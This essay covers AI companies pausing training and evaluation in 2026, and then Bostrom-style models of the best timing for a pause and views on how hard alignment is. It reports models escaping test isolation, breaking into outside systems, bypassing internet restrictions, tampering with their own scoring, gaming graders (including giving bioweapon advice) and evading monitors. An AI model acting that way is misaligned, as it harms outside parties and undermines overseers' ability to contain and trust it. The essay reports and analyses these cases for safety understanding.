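In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work because their models had reached computers that should have been off limits. These pauses lasted days or weeks and were much narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023. But in each case an AI company gave up speed for safety, and both companies described how they used the time, which was mostly to contain and monitor their models.

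The table relies mainly on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by attempting tasks and learning from its scores. A training environment is a set of these tasks and the software that scores them.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What was new when it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
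| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From July, running again by 31 August | New rules for outside evaluators |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A monitor that detects escape attempts |
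| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October | Repaired security flaws and tighter network restrictions |

### OpenAI's first pause

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI later concluded that Astra could do this. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

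Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It soon let some code run again under tighter limits, then decided case by case what else could resume. Engineers separated risky work from the internet and from other internal networks, so a model that broke through one barrier would face another.

OpenAI previously monitored only the uses it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. The company also did some alignment work, such as training models at more stages to be honest about what they had done.

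Other research and product work continued during the pause. After the two weeks, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale training under stricter controls, though on 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, but the company didn't say in its announcement how many people or chips it moved, so outsiders can't estimate how much faster than usual safety research went.

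Some safety research may have slowed down. Much of OpenAI's research could resume only after moving to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, but a significant amount of research was still on hold as of 18 August. A pause that follows a security failure can interrupt the safety experiments that advocates of a pause want to speed up.

### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations, because someone had mistakenly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case, from a test in which it deliberately gave Claude internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes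 that the Claude models, like OpenAI's, seemed to be trying to finish their tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

Halting outside cyber evaluations did not itself slow the development of more capable AI, since they are safety tests. Only the pause in higher-risk environments stopped any training.

While its evaluations were on hold, Anthropic built a monitor that recognises attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It adapted the monitor for training so that models would not learn to evade it. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger isolation and searched the records of recent evaluations. In tests run inside its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems, but it did find faulty settings that models had used. It asked outside evaluators to check that every test has a solution, because agents given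 an impossible task often look for a way around it.

Anthropic made these changes in about a month, but an earlier, broader effort to improve its security took longer. From early April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and put off most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A company can fix known faults in weeks, but it may need another incident to discover the rest.

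### A month spent on the causes of cheating

The work most relevant to alignment came before the summer's incidents. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and scores that a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

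To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training and several released Claude models behaved much less badly. Faulty environments can therefore cause serious misalignment, and a month was enough to find and repair many of them.

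This is the best evidence from 2026 that a few weeks of work can reduce misalignment. But the experiment compares training that involved heavy cheating with ordinary training, so it doesn't measure how much the April repairs helped. Anthropic thinks the remaining faults may have contributed to the summer's incidents, partly because reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The company also froze the environments rather than all training, so much of this work might not require a pause.

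An even shorter delay dealt with a narrower problem. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats that earned it a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline. It hadn't found the information it was searching for in a stored copy of the web, so it looked for a way to get online and asked a public chatbot for help. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but an automatic stop failed. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said staff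 should pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then testing its defences further. Both steps concerned containment, so OpenAI could complete them without making any model better aligned.

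During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape isolation, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts 11 days, but the wider halt may have been shorter because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

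OpenAI resumed training under tighter network restrictions, still without live internet access. It will keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it didn't explain what those safeguards would be. It also decided not to resume training the model that had bypassed its internet restrictions, even though the scoring had correctly penalised this (*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026)).

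The second incident shows that the first pause left at least one serious gap, but not that the pause achieved nothing. In July the models broke into several companies' systems, whereas in September one agent sent questions to a chatbot and monitoring detected it. The August improvements may have helped limit the harm, but the July models were running a cyberattack test under reduced safeguards, so they were likely to do more damage anyway.

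The slow shutdown led to further changes. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that in November OpenAI introduced a central system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure is not directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, which include the time staff took to decide. OpenAI has also set aside computing power to keep attacking its own defences, which suggests it expects to find more weaknesses.

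Another lasting change is that OpenAI wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. The September run already had a safety case, but it rested on the false assumption that the model could not reach the internet, so the reliability of a safety case depends on how well it has been tested.

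### Whether the models became better aligned

OpenAI reported a large improvement in behaviour. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July attack and tested whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. The two-week pause may have contributed, but the test compares two models that differ in many other ways. To measure the effect of a pause, a company would have to test the same model before and after the work done during it, preferably with tests the people doing that work had not seen.

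It would also need tests that reliably detect misalignment. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a cyber task with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviours are still hard to identify before release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it trains and tests models, so it relies heavily on containment. By then OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised limits as well as the company wanted.

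None of this shows that a few weeks of concentrated alignment work would fail, because neither company devoted a pause to it. The summer pauses followed break-ins, and it was reasonable to secure the computers first. The pauses are good evidence that companies can repair known security faults in weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether a short pause would help with alignment.

### Who checked the work

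The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Outsiders mostly helped investigate the incidents. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised OpenAI, and Anthropic worked with Irregular, which tests AI systems. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

METR and Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but that they had not verified this by late October.

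On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect such behavior. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

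No outside authority required any of these pauses. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can therefore end a pause early, or never start one, if a rival is gaining on it.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by late November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were telling Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than earlier ones. Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, and neither company had announced a general halt.

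## Weighing the safety gained against the cost of waiting

Two companies lost a few weeks of training in the pauses of 2026. A pause that postponed superintelligence could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly five million a month, and a superintelligence that served people well might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these deaths against the safety gained by waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime.

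Bostrom counts only people alive today, and asks which launch date would give them the longest lives on average. In his simplest model, the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if the launch goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

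That figure depends on superintelligence nearly eliminating ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The risk in these models is that everyone dies, which may be less likely than an AI takeover, since a misaligned AI that took control might leave some people alive.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that people can also choose to launch later, and that safety work reduces the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1400. P is the chance that a launch at a given moment would kill everyone. It starts at P₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate k, so after t years it is P₀e^(−kt). A person who waits t years can then expect to live for

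(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P)/m₁

more years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer at a rate of kP a year. But people die at a rate of m₀ while they wait, and a fraction 1 − P of those who die would have survived the launch. The waiting time itself also counts for something, since a year lived before the launch is worth m₁, or 1/1400, of the life expected after it. The best moment to launch comes when the gains from waiting no longer exceed the loss:

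m₁ + kP = m₀(1 − P)

Differentiating the expression for life expectancy and setting the result to zero gives the same equation. Solving it for P shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). The time this takes is

t = (1/k) × ln(P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁))

which is the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If the risk is already below the stopping point, people should launch immediately.

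If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (k is about 0.105), the stopping point is 18.6%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. In the model, 21% of the people alive today die during the wait. But each person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to 64%, and average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but only about 62 million actually do, because most people are young enough to have decades left. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the same rule gives a wait of nearly 20 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so an accurate answer would lie between 9.4 and 20 years.

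### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The waits in this table are Bostrom's, for three levels of initial risk. The second column follows from the stopping rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
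| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point. In the model, 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting therefore does more harm than good from the first day. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after two years only half a percentage point is left to remove. The best wait is longest between these extremes, peaking at about 9.6 years when a 50% risk falls by a little under 8% a year.

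Slow progress can thus be a reason against pausing, even for someone who thinks the danger is great, but this depends on how great the danger is. At an initial risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is over 14 years, because an immediate launch would save so few people.

Bostrom then adds other things people care about to the calculation. If they value each year 3% less than the year before, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant centuries of life after a launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live a long time.

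People of different ages would also choose different dates. In the same example, the basic rule gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

### If the risk fell all at once

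Bostrom doesn't consider a threshold, but his assumptions let us calculate its effect. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until alignment is solved after T years, then drops to zero. Launching today still gives people 700 years on average. Launching after t years, with alignment unsolved, gives them 40 + 660e^(−t/40). This average falls with every month of waiting, so any pause that ends before T shortens people's lives on average without reducing the risk.

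Waiting until alignment is solved at time T gives 40 + 1,360e^(−T/40) years, which is more than 700 only if T is under about 29 years. If alignment takes longer, so many people die during the wait that it isn't worthwhile, even though the launch would then be perfectly safe. A more realistic death rate would raise this limit but would not make pauses too short to solve alignment more useful.

A one-year pause raises average life expectancy by 52 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but lowers it by 16 years if the risk stays at 50% because the threshold is further off. The initial danger, the death rate and the benefits of success are the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from whether progress is gradual or depends on reaching a threshold. Someone unsure which version is right should still want the pause if they give the gradual one more than about a 24% chance.

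Both calculations assume that people know how the risk will fall. If they don't know T but think there is a 10% chance each year of reaching it, the risk averaged over the possible values of T falls by 10% a year, and the best fixed wait is again 9.4 years.

### Pausing when the real system exists

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom, like the supporters of a late pause, expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch as a superintelligence. They would solve the easiest problems first, and then progress would slow again.

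He models this as a series of phases. In his first scenario, the system already exists and the risk falls as follows. The last column shows how a risk that started at 50% would change.

| Phase of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study of the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
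| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling |

The first phase removes about four percentage points of risk a month, the second less than one, and the third about a tenth of one. For a system with a 5% initial risk, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. It lasts 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when a phase ends, because waiting is worthwhile only while progress is fast enough to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, and progress suddenly drops below that rate when the next phase begins. The clustering therefore results from dividing progress into phases with sharp boundaries, and the 3.6-month figure is not a forecast.

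A pause of a few months is worth so much here because Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress. He bases this on reasoning about how research would go, not on measurements, and experiments so far on the speed of alignment research have used much weaker systems. The burst matters most for moderate risks. If a 20% risk fell by only 5% a year from the start, his basic stopping rule would favour launching immediately.

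The burst also makes Bostrom more willing to hurry before the capable system exists. He sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario the system is five years away, and the initial risk of 50% falls by 5% a year until then. If people could choose when to build it, their best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80% initial risk, they would do better to let the five years pass first.

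This conflicts with any proposal to pause now only if the later burst of work would be nearly as productive without the earlier work. Five years of research on weaker models might prepare people to make good use of the real system. Hurrying would also give up five years of the slow, sequential thinking that Soares believes alignment needs.

How long to pause at that stage also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world deadlier, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If that doubled the death rate, the best pause in the first scenario would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6 at an initial risk of 80%. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, the best pause at the same risk would rise to 18 years. Even the prospect of a cure for ageing would have much of this effect,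 because people could then expect to survive a long wait. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is, though the best pause depends heavily on it.

### Using a pause to learn how large the risk is

People can also learn during a pause whether they need a longer one. Suppose again that alignment has a threshold and researchers have a 10% chance of reaching it each year, but now they can tell when they have reached it. They could launch then instead of after a fixed 9.4 years. The average wait would hardly change, at about 9.5 years, but life expectancy would rise from 910 years to about 1,140, because they would no longer launch too early when alignment was hard or wait longer than necessary when it was easy.

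Bostrom's version has less reliable tests. Nobody knows the risk when the capable system first appears, and it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass nine times out of ten.

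Even such a weak test can be informative. With the phases in the table, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40%. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to 64%. The two results might well lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep waiting.

With the best use of the tests, the average pause in this scenario is 1.4 years for a system that started with a 1% risk, 4.9 years for one that started at 50% and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Without tests, the pause would have to be the same length for every system, and the best length would be 3.9 years. Across all seven possibilities, testing lengthens the average pause to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

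Testing can also shorten a pause. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead of 5% in the third phase, the best pause without tests is 6.3 years, and testing reduces the average pause to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people gain more from the earlier launches than they lose from the added risk. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the overall benefit of testing ranges from almost nothing to 3.6%. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

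In Bostrom's model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. Real tests may not work this way, because a misaligned AI that hid its aims could pass more easily than a safer but less capable system. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Counting the people who come later

Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leave out everyone who hasn't been born yet. If superintelligence kills all eight billion people alive, the loss in these models is the rest of their lives, with nothing added for the end of humanity. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people plainly do care whether humanity survives, and that earlier generations who reasoned as the paper does would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

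Another reader replied that people show little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite decades of debate about the climate. Bostrom likewise thought that governments act more as if their aim were to benefit their present citizens than all possible future people. But he also wrote that he would endorse the paper's perspective only as one part of a more plausible view. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival would justify waiting longer than these models suggest.

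Bostrom once argued from the opposite perspective. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered how many people could live if humanity spread through space, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years. The future could be so long that even such a delay would lose little of it. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1%.

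This doesn't mean people should wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. In Damon Binder's 2021 model of this trade-off, the drawback of waiting is the yearly risk, h, that humanity dies out from causes other than AI, and the deaths of individuals don't count. The best time to launch is when kP = h(1 − P), which is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule, with the risk to humanity in place of each person's risk of dying.

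The results are very different because humanity is much less likely to die in a given year than a person is. Suppose humanity's yearly chance, h, is 0.1%, and AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People should then wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. They should wait less if h is much higher. For example, the best wait is about 20 years if the chance of collapse within a century is 50%, the low end of Alexander's guess, and we treat every collapse as permanent.

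A failed pause also does much less harm when future generations are counted. With h at 0.1% and a threshold still out of reach, a one-year pause lowers humanity's chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the same pause raises that chance by almost five points. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should therefore want the pause even if they saw just over a 1% chance that risk falls gradually like this, compared with the 24% needed in Bostrom's model. They would be willing to wait nearly 700 years for a known threshold.

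### How a pause can do harm

These calculations treat a pause only as a delay. Bostrom warns that real pauses have other effects, some of which could outweigh the safety gained. If a pause came too early, researchers might learn little from it, and people might conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help more. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A government might also exempt its military, which could shift AI development to people more interested in destructive uses and less open to outside scrutiny.

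A pause could also last too long. Bostrom describes how this might happen even if nobody wanted to ban superintelligence. Those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to live, so they would have good personal reasons to wait. By the time they grew old, others like them would have taken their place. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but not if a single company or international body controlled the decision.

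The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A company's own pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it results from a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the hardest to end, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere. The body enforcing it might also gain enough power to threaten people's freedom.

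Bostrom sees fewer of these problems with a short pause that rivals agree on. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced and both about to build dangerous systems, neither could safely stop alone. Their governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and perhaps send inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle. The end date would make the pause less likely to become a permanent ban, but it would let training resume even if researchers had not made the systems safe.

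## How beliefs about alignment difficulty settle the answer

How much good a pause does before it ends depends largely on how hard alignment is. Two scales from 2023 help show where people disagree about that difficulty.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training on human ratings are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also mentions a "near-pessimistic" case, in which people might halt AI progress while they work on safety. MIRI's view that alignment needs decades fits this case best, since MIRI thinks people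 could eventually succeed.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the range more finely. He started from a thread by Anthropic's Chris Olah, who compared alignment to problems ranging from building a steam engine to settling P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align AI capable of transforming the world.

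At level 1, sensible instructions are enough. Level 2 requires careful training on ratings from people, and level 3 adds ratings from AI. At level 4, people need AI to help them supervise work they can't check alone, and at level 5 they also need it to research better ways of supervising. Level 6 adds tools that detect deception inside the model. At level 7 even those tools fail, but researchers can still learn from contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems. At level 8 such experiments are useless or too dangerous, so researchers need a theory in advance. At level 9, alignment requires abandoning deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading models, and at level 10 it is impossible.

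Martin thought difficulty jumped sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He admitted that the order was his own guess, and that a technique high on the scale might be easier to develop than one below it. In 2023 he placed standard practice between levels 2 and 3. He also thought the level a model needs could rise with its capabilities, so that GPT-4 might need only level 2 or 3 and its successor level 5. A pause would stop that rise for a while and let the methods catch up.

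### Who holds which view

Dean Ball of OpenAI is among the optimists. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as expecting things to go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence", though Ball doubts that moderate prudence is easy to achieve. Mowshowitz thinks Ball is so hopeful because he doesn't expect superintelligence to take the form that Mowshowitz and others do. People can therefore disagree about how much alignment work remains because they expect different kinds of AI.

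Many researchers at AI companies hold something like the intermediate view. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that people still have to do the work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would expect people to succeed if they only had to train away easily detected faults, but he thinks the hard part is still to come.

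Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that practically all the work lies in making death anything less than certain. He thought that once people had done that, they could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort. This is his logistic curve again, in which early work barely lowers the risk until further work starts to lower it steeply.

### What each length is worth on each view

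Neither scale includes time estimates, so the table adds invented beliefs about T. As before, one research-year is available without a pause, research continues at today's pace, and each entry is the number of percentage points a pause adds to the chance of solving alignment in time.

| View | Belief about T | Six weeks | One year | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (levels 1–3) | Exponential, mean 3 months | 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
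| Easier intermediate (4–5) | Exponential, mean 3 years | 3 | 20 | 69 | 72 |
| Harder intermediate (6–7) | Exponential, mean 15 years | 0.7 | 6 | 46 | 81 |
| Near-pessimistic (8–9) | Normal, mean 30 years, standard deviation 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 58 |
| Pessimistic (10) | No solution exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-year pause is worth most to people in the second row. An optimist who becomes worried enough to move into that row should value the pause ten times as much as before, but someone who then moves on to the near-pessimistic row should expect almost nothing from it. Bad news about alignment can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a short pause, depending on what a person believed before.

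Few people are sure which row is right. Someone who gave each of the five rows an equal chance would expect about 0.8 points from a six-week pause, 6 from one year, 23 from ten years and 42 from thirty. The ten-year pause is worth about four times as much as the one-year pause, so each of its years is worth less on average.

In the last row, no pause can lead to a solution, though people would still gain the years of delay. Anthropic said that in such a world it would try to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and then sound the alarm. A pause could give researchers time to gather this evidence, which might persuade governments to make the pause permanent.

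### The exchange between Arnold and Greenblatt

In March 2025, Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, criticised Anthropic's strategy in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. He believed the company was willing to slow down for perhaps six to twelve months shortly before AI became dangerous. He wished it would also tell people that they might have to stop for more than a decade.

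Arnold thought there was at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence would be "Real Hard". Developers would have to give an AI an abstract goal that it would keep even as its understanding of the world changed completely. Philosophers have argued about some of the concepts involved for thousands of years. Like Soares, Arnold suspected that the necessary thinking has to be done in sequence and could take 10 to 30 years.

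Arnold thought a reasonable person might give only a 15% chance that alignment needs a long pause, but that even then it would be crazy to race as Anthropic was doing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had argued with him about this, agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance at about 5%. Hatfield-Dodds later said 2% to 5%, though he might go much higher on the claim that alignment needs at least several years of sequential research with stronger models. Arnold conceded that if he believed 5%, he would be unsure how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse of AI.

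Drake Thomas of Anthropic questioned whether anyone needs to align an unboundedly powerful system straight away. He asked whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way people could clearly see was good, and whether that one could help align the next. Before this process broke down, people might reach an AI strong enough to stop anyone from building reckless AI, then take their time over the rest. Arnold found this fairly reasonable and said he hadn't seen the pessimists answer it thoroughly. But the only technology he could imagine using to stop reckless AI development was one that made people much smarter. He suspected that an AI able to invent it quickly would already need the kind of alignment he considered so hard.

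Greenblatt replied in the comments on the post. He put the chance that alignment needs a pause of 10 to 30 years at about 5%, but he didn't see why the number mattered so much, since his strategy would be the same at 15% or 50% if his other beliefs didn't change. He guessed that a well-timed one-year pause would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%, though he stressed that he had very low confidence in these figures. He thought such a pause would be much easier to get than a 20-year one.

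Greenblatt's definition of a one-year pause is quite demanding. Developers would devote a year's worth of delay to safety, for example by stopping all progress for a year and putting all of the AI companies' resources into safety research. They could instead put half of their computing power and researchers into safety for two years, around the time when AI can fully automate AI research. He also assumed that the organisation in charge was moderately competent and took the risk somewhat seriously.

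A law that only stopped training for twelve months would achieve much less than Greenblatt's pause. If a company normally gives 5% of its resources to safety, that pause would multiply its safety resources by twenty. If progress grows with the square root of resources, safety research would go about 4.5 times as fast. In August 2026, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on what he considered the critical alignment problems, so a company like OpenAI would have to change a lot to carry out such a pause.

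Someone must also recognise the right moment to pause. One reader in the same discussion doubted that Anthropic could, because it is often unclear whether a model that misbehaves in a test did so on purpose. The reader expected the decision to depend on the intuitions of employees who own shares in the company, which a pause of months or years might destroy. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would probably have no lead to use for a pause, and might be about three months behind.

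### How far Greenblatt's claim holds

If a one-year pause achieves nothing in the hard cases, where alignment needs 10 to 30 years, then Greenblatt's overall gain of 20 points must come entirely from the other cases. He gives the hard cases a 5% chance, so the pause must be worth about 21 points in the remaining 95%. If the chance of a hard case rises to 15%, the overall gain falls to 18 points, and at 50% it falls to 10.5.

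So Greenblatt is right that the short pause stays valuable. Even someone who sees a 50% chance that alignment needs decades should expect the pause to cut the risk by more than ten percentage points, if they share his guesses about the easier cases. But they would face a much higher risk after the pause than he would. If every hard case ends in a takeover, that risk is 58% by their estimate and 20% by Greenblatt's.

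Arnold admitted that his argument about the 15% risk wasn't very persuasive as he had stated it. He had been considering how to get the risk down to around 5%, whereas Greenblatt was asking where more effort would reduce it most. Arnold still thought that someone who put the risk at 15% might learn more and raise their estimate above 90%, and so should avoid making a long pause harder to get later. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic was only a small part of what made a long pause unlikely, and that it could still change course.

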